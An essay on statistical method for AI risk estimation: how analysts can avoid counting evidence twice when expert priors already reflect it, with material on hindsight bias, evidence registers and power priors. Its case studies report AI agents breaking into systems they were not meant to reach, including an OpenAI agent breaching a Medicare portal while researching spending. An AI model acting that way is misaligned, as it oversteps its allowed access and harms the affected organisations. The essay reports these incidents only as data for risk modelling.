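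An analyst who takes the 1979 Charney estimate as a prior and updates it with the entire temperature record since the 19th century may still count the earlier part of the record twice. The Charney group could already draw on observations from before 1979, and modelers had adjusted their models to resemble the climate of the time. The analyst should use only the change since 1979.

Hindsight is harder to deal with, because it can affect which old estimate an analyst chooses as a prior. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 5°C to 6°C of warming. An analyst today knows that Charney's figure has held up better, and if he chooses it for that reason, the later data have influenced his prior. The defense is that the Charney report was a careful assessment by specialists and would have been the obvious choice in 1979 too. An analyst should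 be able to justify any old estimate in this way, without referring to how well it turned out.

Old estimates can also be ambiguous. Charney's group did not explain what it meant by "probable error". If it meant one standard deviation, the 95th percentile in the calculation above is 4.5°C instead of 4.7°C. The NRC's panelists, by contrast, had to give 5th and 95th percentiles.

Returning to 1979 also means giving up what scientists have learned since, for example about clouds and the climate of the ice ages. Some of that knowledge can be added back as separate evidence. In a large 2020 review, Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined the physics of individual climate processes, the warming since the 19th century and evidence from the distant past. They gave a probability of about two thirds to a range of 2.6°C to 3.9°C, much narrower than Charney's. But each addition needs its own likelihood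 and a check that it doesn't overlap with the others, whereas an expert who answers today can take all of it into account without specifying any likelihoods.

### Dates and AI risk

For most questions about AI risk, it is better to let experts use everything they know and update only with later data. A forecast from several years ago about what attackers can do with AI concerns models that few people still use. It resembles the pipeline data in the *Reactor Safety Study*, except that there may not be thousands of reactor-years to outweigh it. The later understanding that an old estimate leaves out is also a larger loss in a field where the systems change this quickly. (A language model with an early training cutoff has the same drawback.)

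Waiting for new data is easier in AI than in reactor safety when evaluators can test the quantity being estimated. Suppose the expert who read the report on the 20 attack tests states a prior of Beta(7,23) in January. In June the evaluation team runs ten more tests on the same model and succeeds five times. The analyst adds only these and gets Beta(12,28), with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 0.072. If he also added the 20 old tests, he would get Beta(18,42), which has the same mean but a smaller standard deviation of 0.059.

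If the June tests instead use a newer model and the analyst wants that model's success rate, he should give the January distribution less weight, because it describes a different system. If he halves its weight before adding the new tests, he gets Beta(8.5,16.5), with a mean of 34%. Half is a guess. He could instead ask the expert, before she sees the June results, how much she thinks the rate changes between models, as the MYPAN organizers did for two groups of patients. If the models differ a lot, it is simpler to ask her for a new estimate and drop all the data she knew when she gave it. The new estimate should replace the old one, because averaging the two would bring back evidence about the old model.

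For catastrophes, the wait could be as long as it is for large pipe breaks, and a few years without an event are little evidence about the rate of something expected once in thousands of years. The method of Sallaberry and colleagues is more promising here. Analysts could update the rate of less serious events, such as attacks that get through some but not all of a company's defenses, and have experts estimate how often such an event becomes a catastrophe. That estimate would need regular review, because more capable models might make a larger share of these attacks succeed completely. Most changes to reactors since 2004 have made them safer, so an outdated estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but analysts can't assume the same for AI.

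Older estimates are still useful in AI risk models for quantities that don't depend much on the AI model, such as how many people want to cause mass harm. They are also useful when a panel has forecast exactly the quantity the analyst needs and recorded the date. In either case, the analyst can count incidents that happened before the estimate as new evidence if they became public only afterwards.

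## Asking experts to ignore what they already know

If the evidence is already public, nobody wrote down an estimate before it appeared, and waiting for new data would take too long, the analyst can ask for a counterfactual prior. This is an expert's estimate of what they would have believed without the evidence. Working back from imagined results, as in the Walk 'n Watch study, would not remove the influence of that evidence.

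The analyst could instead take the expert's current belief and skip the update. But some models need the evidence as a separate input. For example, a model might update many estimates at once from a database of incidents, or the analyst might want to be able to remove an incident if investigators later find that AI played no part in it.

Suppose that in March an AI agent broke into a payment company and shut it down for nine days. (The incident is invented.) The analyst could ask:

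> Our model adds the March attack separately, so including it in your answer to question 2 would count it twice. In that answer, please also leave out anything you learned because of the attack, such as the investigators' report and the security changes at other companies, but use everything else you know.
>
> 1. Before March, what reasons were there to expect that such an attack would fail, or that nobody would try it?
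> 2. If you did not know about the attack, what probability would you give to AI agents causing at least $1 billion of damage in 2027?
> 3. What probability do you give now, using everything you know?

The analyst explains why the experts should leave the attack out and asks for counterarguments first, because some evidence suggests that both steps help. Question 2 comes before question 3 because an expert who has just stated their current belief may adjust it too little.

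### Whether the question has an answer

Scientists often support a new theory with facts that everyone already knew. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that Bayes' rule seems to give such facts no weight. For a theory T and evidence e, the rule is

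P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e).

Someone who is already certain of e gives it a probability of 1 whether or not T is true, so updating on e doesn't change her probability for T. The change is also small if she is nearly certain of e. For example, if she gives e a probability of 99% and T guarantees e, becoming certain of e multiplies her probability for T by 1/0.99, an increase of about 1%.

Conditioning on evidence an expert already knows leaves her beliefs unchanged. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The result is welcome in elicitation, because a coherent expert doesn't change her mind when she reads a report twice. However, her current beliefs don't show how much the evidence changed them.

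Jefferys replies in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. The analyst can easily recover the likelihood, as in the attack-step example, but no similar calculation gives the prior that the expert held before she read the report.

The philosopher Colin Howson proposed that old evidence e supports T if it would raise the probability of T for somebody who had the same beliefs apart from e. Question 2 asks for that person's probability. The main objection is that there may be no fact about what that person would have believed. Glymour contrasts Mercury's orbit with three coin tosses. Everyone had a definite probability for two heads and one tail before the tosses, so that is the probability to use. Belief in the Mercury anomaly grew over decades, as astronomers calculated it by different methods and got different values, so it is unclear which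 earlier belief to go back to.

The March attack is like the coin tosses, because nobody knew about it before a particular day. Three years without a serious incident are more like Mercury's orbit, because the expert absorbed that evidence gradually and no single date marks when it entered her beliefs. A counterfactual prior is therefore hardest to obtain for reassuring evidence, where double counting is probably most dangerous.

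Glymour also notes that deleting e and whatever implies it is not enough, because one also needs a rule for what else would have been different. The sample question mentions the investigators' report and the security changes, but the expert may also have revised her opinion of hackers' skills without remembering why. *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* (2023) describes experiments in which learning some facts changed people's estimates of related quantities, and this alone was enough to produce hindsight bias.

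Some experts might never have thought about the risk without the evidence, in which case they had no earlier probability for it. Maher (1996) believes that a small change to the counterfactual account can meet this objection. He adds that we may know the evidence would have raised a probability without knowing the exact figures. A risk model needs those figures, though a philosopher may not need them to judge whether evidence supports a theory.

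Alternatively, the analyst can imagine a distribution that precedes all evidence, then update it with everything the expert has learned. The March attack then counts once, and nobody has to imagine a recent past without it. *Degrees of Belief as Basis for Scientific Reasoning* (2012) gives the main objection, which is that such a distribution is arbitrary and can yield almost any degree of support. The 20 attack tests lower the mean from 50% to 32% if the analyst starts from Beta(1,1), which treats every value of p as equally likely, but raise it from 1% to 5.8% if he starts from Beta(1,99). He would also have to write down a likelihood for everything the expert knows, and if he could do that, he would have little need for the expert.

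In some cases, experts shouldn't ignore old evidence. Pregel (2023) objects that scientists who gain a new insight still know the old evidence, and that the change in their actual beliefs is what needs explaining. Suppose investigators discover that an AI agent caused a power cut that experts have known about for years. Only the cause is new information, so the analyst can start with the experts' beliefs from just before the discovery and update them as usual.

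### Experiments on hindsight

Even if question 2 has an answer, people may be unable to give it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as people's inability to recapture the uncertainty they felt beforehand. Experts would need to recapture that uncertainty to give a counterfactual prior.

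The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Four other groups each read one more sentence, which presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of them read something false.

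Students who read that the British had won gave that outcome an average probability of 57.2%, compared with 33.8% in the group that didn't know. Across four events and six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised the probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

Part of this increase could be reasonable, because someone who learns that the British won also learns something about wars of this kind. Fischhoff therefore told another 80 students the outcomes but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. Their probabilities for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know the outcomes. The instruction removed only about 15% of the effect, a reduction small enough to be due to chance.

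Students who didn't know how a therapy case ended gave one possible ending a probability of 6.3%, the lowest in the study. Students who had read that this ending happened, and tried to ignore that knowledge, gave it 19.6%. This is a single comparison between small groups, but many probabilities in AI risk models are even lower than 6.3%.

Asking what somebody else would have thought works little better. When Fischhoff had students guess the answers of others who didn't know the outcome, the guesses were 8.7 points too high. Memory is also unreliable. In a related study, people who had predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. An analyst who wants to know what experts thought before the March attack should therefore prefer a written record to their recollection.

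FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the second experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, finding an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. One failure is *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), with 431 participants in Brazil. They found no significant difference in their main test, and d = 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms, and the result is described in almost the same words, so the two entries may well cover the same participants.

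The wider literature supports a modest hindsight effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If answers are normally distributed, a d of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

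Guilbault and colleagues report that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects on average. Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might reduce the bias. Many psychologists recommend having people consider why the opposite could have happened, which is the purpose of question 1, but the evidence that this works is limited.

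### Jurors, judges and risk assessors

Courts rely on a similar instruction when a jury hears inadmissible evidence. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. However, in one mock trial described in *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, it made no difference whether the judge emphasized the defendant's rights or the accuracy of the verdict.

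In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) tested four aids, including a substantive reason to disregard the evidence and a commitment to do so. The aids seemed to reinforce each other, so they combined all four for a second trial. An analyst could likewise ask experts to agree explicitly to leave out the March attack, rather than rely on the explanation alone.

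*Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* describes jurors who tried so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they began to favor the defendant. An expert who worries about overreacting to a famous incident could also overcorrect, stating a lower probability than she would have given before the incident.

Professional experience can help people ignore what they know, but not reliably. In 2005 Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski reported experiments in which several kinds of inadmissible information influenced judges. However, the judges were able to ignore what a police search had found when they decided whether the police had had sufficient grounds for it. That task is close to what the sample question requires, since the judges had to assess an earlier state of knowledge.

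In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) gave 49 forensic professionals, who assess risk for a living, and 52 first-year psychology students a case description of a young man who had killed his mother. They asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, his risk of re-offending at the time of his release. Some participants also learned that he later committed a violent offense. Others learned this but were instructed to ignore it, because nobody could have known it at the time of the assessment.

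| Information about the later offense | Average rating, students | Average rating, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 44.6 |
| Told about it | 78.5 | 49.7 |
| Told about it and instructed to ignore it | 63.9 | 45.2 |

Among the students, the instruction removed about 70% of the effect, far more than in Fischhoff's experiment. Weber and colleagues suggest it worked because it was specific to the task and came just as participants made their rating. The professionals showed no significant bias even without the instruction, perhaps because colleagues, lawyers and judges routinely examine their assessments.

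But each group had only 13 to 22 professionals. The 95% interval for the effect of knowing about the offense runs from roughly -10 to +20 points, so the study can't rule out a bias as large as the one Fischhoff found. In other research, Guilbault and colleagues found that expertise made no difference to hindsight bias, while a 2017 study cited by Weber and colleagues found that expertise made it worse.

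AI risk experts also face a harder task than the professionals did. The professionals had to disregard one sentence they had read about a stranger, while an AI security expert may have spent months discussing the March attack and revising other opinions because of it. She also gets little of the feedback that may have protected the professionals, because the catastrophes she forecasts have not happened. Training might help her, but an analyst has no good reason to assume it will remove the whole overlap.

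### How much double counting remains

Suppose the expert would have answered question 2 with 2% before March, and the attack multiplies the odds by 5. Her belief should then rise to 9.3%. The overlap share w is the fraction of the attack's weight that she leaves in her answer. If she overcorrects, w is negative and the attack counts less than once.

| Overlap share w | Stated counterfactual prior | After the update | Times the attack counts |
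|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 33.8% | 2 |
| 0.85 | 7.4% | 28.6% | 1.85 |
| 0.3 | 3.2% | 14.2% | 1.3 |
| 0 | 2.0% | 9.3% | 1 |
| −0.25 | 1.3% | 6.4% | 0.75 |

The second and third rows correspond only roughly to Fischhoff's students and to those of Weber and colleagues, because the experiments measured shifts in points on a scale, while w concerns the weight of the evidence. Still, if the expert does no better than Fischhoff's students, the analyst gets 28.6%. He would have been much closer to the truth using her current belief of 9.3% without an update.

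There is another reason for caution about these rows. Fischhoff's students judged how likely the reported outcome itself had been, whereas question 2 concerns a different event, the $1 billion of damage. A procedure that Glymour sketches for old evidence can connect the two. The analyst asks how likely the March attack would have seemed beforehand, and what the risk would be now if March had passed without it. Suppose the honest answers are 15% and 0.7%. The counterfactual prior is then

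0.15 × 9.3% + 0.85 × 0.7% = 2.0%.

If hindsight doubles the odds that the expert gives to the attack, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, she says 26% instead of 15%. The counterfactual prior rises to 2.9%, and the posterior is about 13% instead of 9.3%. This corresponds to an overlap share of about a quarter, so asking in two steps may distort the result less than asking directly. This assumes that hindsight doesn't affect her estimate of what the risk would be without the attack, which nobody seems to have tested.

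### The case for asking anyway

Despite these problems, a counterfactual prior has an advantage over an ordinary elicited distribution, where the analyst doesn't know which evidence the expert included. An analyst who treats a stated 9.3% as a prior assumes, usually without writing it down, that the March attack had no influence on it. Asking the expert for estimates both with and without the attack makes that assumption visible, because anyone can compare her answers. An expert who says 7.4% without the attack and 9.3% with it implies that the attack multiplied the odds by only about 1.3. If the analyst is about to apply a factor of 5, either he and the expert disagree about the strength of the evidence or she has not managed to set it aside. He can raise this with her before he runs the update.

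The analyst can also compare the answers with those of people who never saw the evidence, as Fischhoff compared his students with a group that didn't know the outcome. This is impossible for an attack that made headlines everywhere, but many evaluation reports and minor incidents reach only part of a field. If specialists who haven't read a report give 2% and those who have read it give a counterfactual prior of 7%, the second group's estimate probably still reflects much of the report.

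People who missed a report may also follow the field less closely than those who read it, or trust different sources. The analyst should ask both groups some questions that the report isn't relevant to. If they agree on those, the gap on the main question is more likely to come from the report. If they differ there too, he can't tell how much of the gap comes from hindsight and how much from expertise.

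## How to detect the overlap and correct for it

An analyst can better compare experts who have read a report with those who haven't if he records from the start what each expert knows and, where possible, decides who sees the evidence.

### An evidence register

An evidence register is a table with one row for each item of evidence in the risk model. Each row lists when the item became public, who had seen it before then, and which estimates in the model use it. A register helps a little with integrating evidence and tracking a model's assumptions, both of which Jackson and colleagues count among the open questions in AI risk modeling.

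The register should include what the organizers tell the experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which experts estimated how likely an attacker was to create malware with the help of a language model. The organizers gave them a baseline of 25% for the same attacker without a model, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. The experts' answers therefore reflect the forecasters' opinion, and an analyst who later pooled the two groups' estimates would count that opinion twice.

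The date of an event is a poor guide to when experts learned about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of past agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, whose staff noticed the email a day later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, and the government announced it later that month.

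A panel of outside experts questioned in August could not have known about the June Medicare breach. The overlap share is 0, so the analyst should count the incident in full. If he sorted the evidence by event date, he would assume the panel knew about the breach and wrongly leave it out. The panel would have known about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack came after the Medicare breach, but it made headlines in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

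| Item | Happened | Became public | Who knew earlier | Estimate that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on 20 attack tests (illustrative) | February | May | Evaluation team | Success probability of the attack step |
| Medicare portal breach | June | Late September | OpenAI's security team by August 12, Services Australia from September 11 | Yearly rate of break-ins by AI agents |
| Hugging Face attack | July | July | Unknown | Yearly rate of break-ins by AI agents |

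The fourth column matters because AI risk panels often include people from AI companies. A member of OpenAI's security team could have known about the Medicare breach in August, when nobody else on the panel did. Asking her about the breach by name could reveal it to the others, so the analyst should ask every expert, in general terms and in private, whether they have access to unpublished incident reports. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Any company needs some time for that, so similar delays are likely.

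The analyst also has to keep adding past incidents to the register as they are disclosed. In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into a New South Wales government website in June. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the company was still reviewing its records month by month, had notified more than 100 organizations, and expected to notify more about past events.

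Late disclosures can correct a record that experts had found reassuring. In the earlier example of three quiet years, the expert's stated belief was Gamma(1, 5 years), with a mean of 0.20 incidents a year. Suppose a company then reveals that an incident did happen in one of those years. The analyst should add one incident but no time, because the expert has already counted the three years. The result is Gamma(2, 5 years), with a mean of 0.40. If he enters the incident together with its three years of observation, he gets Gamma(2, 8 years) and a mean of only 0.25. (An expert who had allowed for undisclosed incidents should move less than this.)

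### Signs that experts used the evidence

The register shows which experts could have known about an item, but not whether it influenced their answers. An analyst can look for signs of influence in the answers, though each sign has other possible causes.

The simplest sign that an expert has seen an item is a citation. An expert who mentions the report on the 20 attack tests in her rationale had clearly seen it. But she may have mentioned it only to explain why she ignored it, and an expert who doesn't mention it may have absorbed its conclusions from colleagues. The rationales that Lorenz and Fritz sorted explained almost none of the variation in the estimates. Citations therefore give a minimum for how many experts had seen an item but are little help in estimating w. Giving experts a checklist of reports works better than waiting for them to mention one, especially if the analyst adds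 a few invented titles to measure how often people claim to have read something that doesn't exist.

The analyst can also compare the equivalent sample size of an expert's distribution with the number of observations in the evidence. Beta(7,23) has the weight of 30 observations, so it could already include all 20 tests. Beta(1,9) has the weight of only ten, so it can't include all 20 at full weight. A surprisingly narrow distribution from an expert with little direct experience of the attack step suggests that she knows about the tests.

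Overconfidence also narrows experts' distributions, so a narrow one doesn't prove that the expert has seen the data. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, report that experts' 95% intervals have contained as few as 65% of the true values. If the errors are normal, those intervals are about half as wide as they should be, and the distributions imply 4.4 times as many observations as the experts' knowledge is worth. An expert whose knowledge is worth ten observations could then state a distribution worth 44 without having seen any test results. Experts who have seen the data can also give wide distributions, as the reactor panel did although it knew the whole operating record.

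A third approach is to show the experts the report after their first answers and see how much they change their estimates. An expert who starts from Beta(1,9) and has never seen the tests should go from 10% to 23.3%, which closes two thirds of the gap to the observed 30%. Economists call this fraction the learning rate. An expert who has already taken all 20 tests into account should have a learning rate of zero.

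Experts may have other reasons for not updating, however. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, points out that people who already hold precise beliefs update little when they receive new information. He gives the example of a homeowner who has followed house prices closely because she is deciding whether to refinance. The learning rate also depends on how informative people think the evidence is (*Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, 2023).

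Experts can also change their estimates when they shouldn't. Rereading a familiar report may sway them again, and answers sometimes shift merely because someone repeats the question. The analyst can estimate the second effect by asking a few experts again without showing them anything.

Finally, the elicited distribution may fit the data suspiciously well. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* describes a way to measure the fit. The method takes the discrepancy between an expert's distribution and the distribution that the data imply almost by themselves, and divides it by the same discrepancy for an uninformative prior. A ratio above 1 counts as disagreement. In the attack-step example, with a uniform distribution as the uninformative prior, the ratio is 2.0 for Beta(1,9) and 0.6 for Beta(7,23).

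The criterion was designed to identify the experts who best predict new data, so a low ratio normally counts in an expert's favor. Here the expert with the low ratio had read the results. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether an expert had seen the results or is good at judging attacks.

Close agreement is also weak evidence when there are few incidents. An expert who hasn't taken the three incident-free years into account, and whose distribution is Gamma(1, 2 years), gives a 40% chance to three years without an incident. An expert who has taken them into account, and whose distribution is Gamma(1, 5 years), gives about 63%. The incident-free record is only 1.6 times as probable under the second distribution as under the first, which is too small a difference to tell the two experts apart.

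### Randomly choosing who sees the report

The analyst can avoid most of these ambiguities by randomly choosing which experts see a report. Half the panel gets an evidence dossier that includes the report, and the other half gets the same dossier without it. The two groups answer separately, because one remark in a joint discussion would reveal the report's contents to everyone. Random selection makes the groups similar on average in experience, caution and what else they have read, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the report. The report must be unpublished or little known, because otherwise the second group will have seen it too.

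Suppose experts who haven't seen the report state a prior of Beta(1,9), and experts who have seen it state Beta(3,13.67), which has a mean of 18%. The report contained six successes and 14 failures. The second prior has two more successes and 4.67 more failures than the first, a third of the report's counts, so the overlap share is w = 1/3. The remaining two thirds of the evidence is four successes and 9.33 failures. Adding these to Beta(3,13.67) gives Beta(7,23), the posterior from counting the report once.

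The match doesn't independently confirm the method, because the analyst calculated w from the difference between the same two groups. If he has a group that hasn't seen the report, he doesn't need w and can update that group's Beta(1,9) prior with all 20 tests. The value of w is useful for people outside the experiment, such as specialists who read the report before the study began, or for a similar report that everyone already knows. Using w in these cases assumes that people gave such evidence about as much weight as the experts in the experiment did.

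When the prior already includes different fractions of the successes and failures, the analyst should handle them separately. If the group with the report had stated Beta(4,12.67), its prior would have included half of the successes but only about a quarter of the failures. The analyst would then add the missing three successes and 10.33 failures, which again gives Beta(7,23).

It is easy to confuse w with the movement of the mean. The report moved the mean from 10% to 18%, a learning rate of 0.4, whereas full use of the report would have given two thirds. Dividing one by the other suggests that the experts used 60% of the evidence, but each further test moves the mean by less than the one before. With r for the learning rate, m for the equivalent sample size of the starting belief and n for the number of tests, the right formula is

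w = m × r / [n × (1 − r)],

which gives 10 × 0.4 / (20 × 0.6) = 1/3. It needs the width of only the first group's distribution, an advantage when experts are better at stating a central value than a range.

The main obstacle is having too few experts. The malware workshop followed the advice that groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion, but we learn almost nothing from splitting five people into two groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a larger panel of 272 experts, 34 to 163 of whom rated each type of risk.

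If individual estimates of p have a standard deviation of, for example, 12 percentage points, the eight-point difference has a standard error of 4.1 with 17 experts in each half, so it could just about be due to chance. With 81 in each half, the standard error is 1.9, but the 95% interval for w is still roughly 0.14 to 0.70 if the analyst treats the starting belief as known. The final estimate is less sensitive, since completing the update of Beta(3,13.67) gives a mean between 21% and 24% across that interval.

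### Choosing a correction

With an estimate of w, the analyst can compare the possible corrections. The table shows them applied to the experts who had seen the report and stated Beta(3,13.67).

| Correction | Result | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | Beta(3,13.67) | 18.0% | 0.091 |
| Full update | Beta(9,27.67) | 24.5% | 0.070 |
| Fractional update, with the remaining two thirds | Beta(7,23) | 23.3% | 0.076 |
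| Dividing out the full likelihood | Beta(−3,−0.33) | None | None |

The fractional update raises the likelihood to the power 1 − w, where w is the share of the report already reflected in the prior, so that the report counts only once in total. In this example, it gives the correct posterior. The full update counts a third of the report twice, which makes the mean 1.2 points too high and the distribution too narrow. Not updating leaves the mean 5.3 points too low.

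Dropping evidence to avoid double counting can therefore do more harm than counting some of it twice. In this example, the full update gives a more accurate mean than dropping the evidence when w is below about 0.65. But it always overstates the precision, so an analyst who cares about the spread has reason to be wary of it even then.

Dividing out the full likelihood recovers the experts' original belief if they took the whole report into account. Their prior would then be Beta(7,23), and subtracting the report's 6 successes and 14 failures would leave Beta(1,9). But these experts included only a third of the report, so subtracting all of it leaves negative parameters, which a beta distribution can't have.

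The failure is visible in this example. If the experts had instead started with a much firmer belief, such as Beta(10,90), and included a third of the report, they would state Beta(12,94.67). Dividing out the full likelihood would then give Beta(6,80.67), a valid distribution with a mean of 6.9%, although the experts started at 10%. The analyst couldn't tell from this result that he had subtracted too much. If he then updated with the report, he would return to the Beta(12,94.67) that the experts stated, because dividing out the full likelihood and updating with it cancel out, whatever the value of w.

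The analyst doesn't need a fraction when the register shows which tests the experts had seen. If they had seen ten of the twenty, he should add the other ten at full weight. This also deals with selective knowledge, such as when the experts had heard of the successes but not the failures.

For the probability of a single event, he raises the Bayes factor to the power 1 − w. In the earlier example of the March attack, an expert whose overlap share w was 0.3 stated a counterfactual prior of 3.2%, and the attack had a Bayes factor of 5. Her odds should rise by a factor of 5 to the power 0.7, or about 3.1, which gives the correct 9.3%.

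### When the overlap share is unknown

Most teams will have no experiment and only a vague idea of w, so they should report the result for a range of values instead of choosing one without disclosing it. In the attack-step example, w = 1 gives 18%, w = 0.5 gives 22.5% and w = 0 gives 24.5%.

The stated distribution can narrow the range. Beta(3,13.67) contains only three successes, so it can't include more than half of the report's six. If the experts used successes and failures in proportion and the analyst trusts the width of their distribution, w is below 0.5 and the answer lies between 22.5% and 24.5%. The analyst should also give the wider range, because overconfident experts can state a distribution that represents more observations than their knowledge justifies.

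The range is often much wider for rare events. With a stated 3.2% and a Bayes factor of 5, the updated probability ranges from 3.2% if w is 1 to 14.2% if w is 0. If the decision would be the same at both ends, the team doesn't need to spend more time on w. But if the team has agreed to act above 10%, for example, the decision depends on w, and further interviews about what the experts had read are worthwhile.

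Engineers face a similar problem when they combine position estimates from several robots without knowing how much information the estimates share. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates, each with a variance of 1, combine to a variance of 0.5 if their errors are independent, but not if one is a copy of the other.

Covariance intersection is a technique for combining estimates when the correlation between them is unknown. Analysts combine independent estimates by adding their precisions (each is one divided by the estimate's variance). Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of the precisions, with weights that add up to one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends it because the result stays reliable whatever the correlation.

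For a single quantity, the weighting with the smallest variance puts all the weight on the more precise of the two estimates. The experts' distribution has a standard deviation of 0.091, and the 20 tests alone have one of about 0.10, so the method would keep the experts' 18% and ignore the tests. This is a cautious way to set the width of an interval, but it may give a bad mean, as the comparison of corrections showed. It also protects against false precision only if the experts weren't overconfident.

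### Who should weigh the evidence

The arithmetic so far assumes that the tests deserve their full weight and that the experts who gave them a third of that weight used too little of the report. But the experts may have discounted the tests because they considered them easier than real attacks. The experiment can't show how large that discount should have been, because it measures only how far the report moved the experts.

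Statisticians disagree about what to do next. Some would treat an informed expert's 18% as final, or report it beside the data as a separate source of information, rather than feed it into a formula. The criterion for ranking experts comes from this approach. It measures how well experts and data agree, and *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts’ Beliefs* allows that the data may be wrong. If the experts say 18% and the tests show 30%, the disagreement may reveal that the evaluation team faced no defenders, which averaging the two figures would hide.

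*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) also supports this camp, comparing a statistical model to a lens that may filter out observations an engineer would sensibly use. The beta model, for instance, records only whether each test succeeded. An expert who reads the transcripts might notice that four of the six successes relied on the same outdated software. If her new estimate differs from the formula's, the model may be wrong rather than the expert. Formal updating also carries over any errors in a badly calibrated prior, and nobody has been able to check experts' calibration on most questions about AI catastrophes.

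Sometimes an event that provides evidence also leads people to change what is being estimated. Falconer and colleagues discuss a company that wants the probability that its new security system will fail. If somebody breaches the system, the company will probably change it, and a new elicitation may then make more sense than updating beliefs about the old system. After the Medicare breach, according to Information Age, an Australian minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform, so an updated estimate for the old portal would be of little use.

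The other camp updates formally because people are poor judges of how much weight evidence deserves. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants gave signals less weight when they were more confident beforehand, even though the signals' accuracy was fixed and confidence should have made no difference. They also gave relatively more weight to weaker signals than to stronger ones. The psychologists in the study by van den Akker and colleagues often underestimated the evidence too. Experts on AI risk may well be both confident and slow to update, in which case their 18% is too low and the formula corrects it.

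Formal updating also has the practical advantage that other people can check the likelihood and change or remove it, but they can only remove one item from an expert's overall judgment by asking her what her prior would have been without it.

The right choice depends on the type of evidence, but the two methods are most useful together. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* notes that engineers can both update a distribution and ask the same experts again, and that comparing the answers tests the model as well as the experts. If the experts stay at 18% although the formula gives 23.3%, and one of them can name a reason, such as the missing defenders, the analyst can use that reason to improve the likelihood. If nobody can name one, the formula is probably the better guide for simple counts like these. For a complicated incident whose likelihood is a guess, the experts' judgment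 deserves more trust.

### Likelihoods raised to a fraction

A critic could object that fractional likelihoods are ad hoc. Nobody ran 13.3 tests and saw four successes. The likelihood raised to the power two thirds is not the probability of any actual observation, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover using two thirds of a report.

If the experts' distribution is the prior they held before seeing the report times the likelihood to the power one third, multiplying it by the likelihood to the power two thirds gives the same result as ordinary Bayesian updating on the whole report. That assumption about the experts is questionable, because people don't absorb an exact fraction of a report.

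Statisticians use the same device, called a power prior, to add older data to a new analysis. They raise the likelihood of the older data to an exponent between 0, which ignores the data, and 1, which uses them fully. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, credits Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha with showing that, for a given exponent, the power prior is the best compromise between these two extremes, in the sense that it minimizes a weighted sum of its divergences from them.

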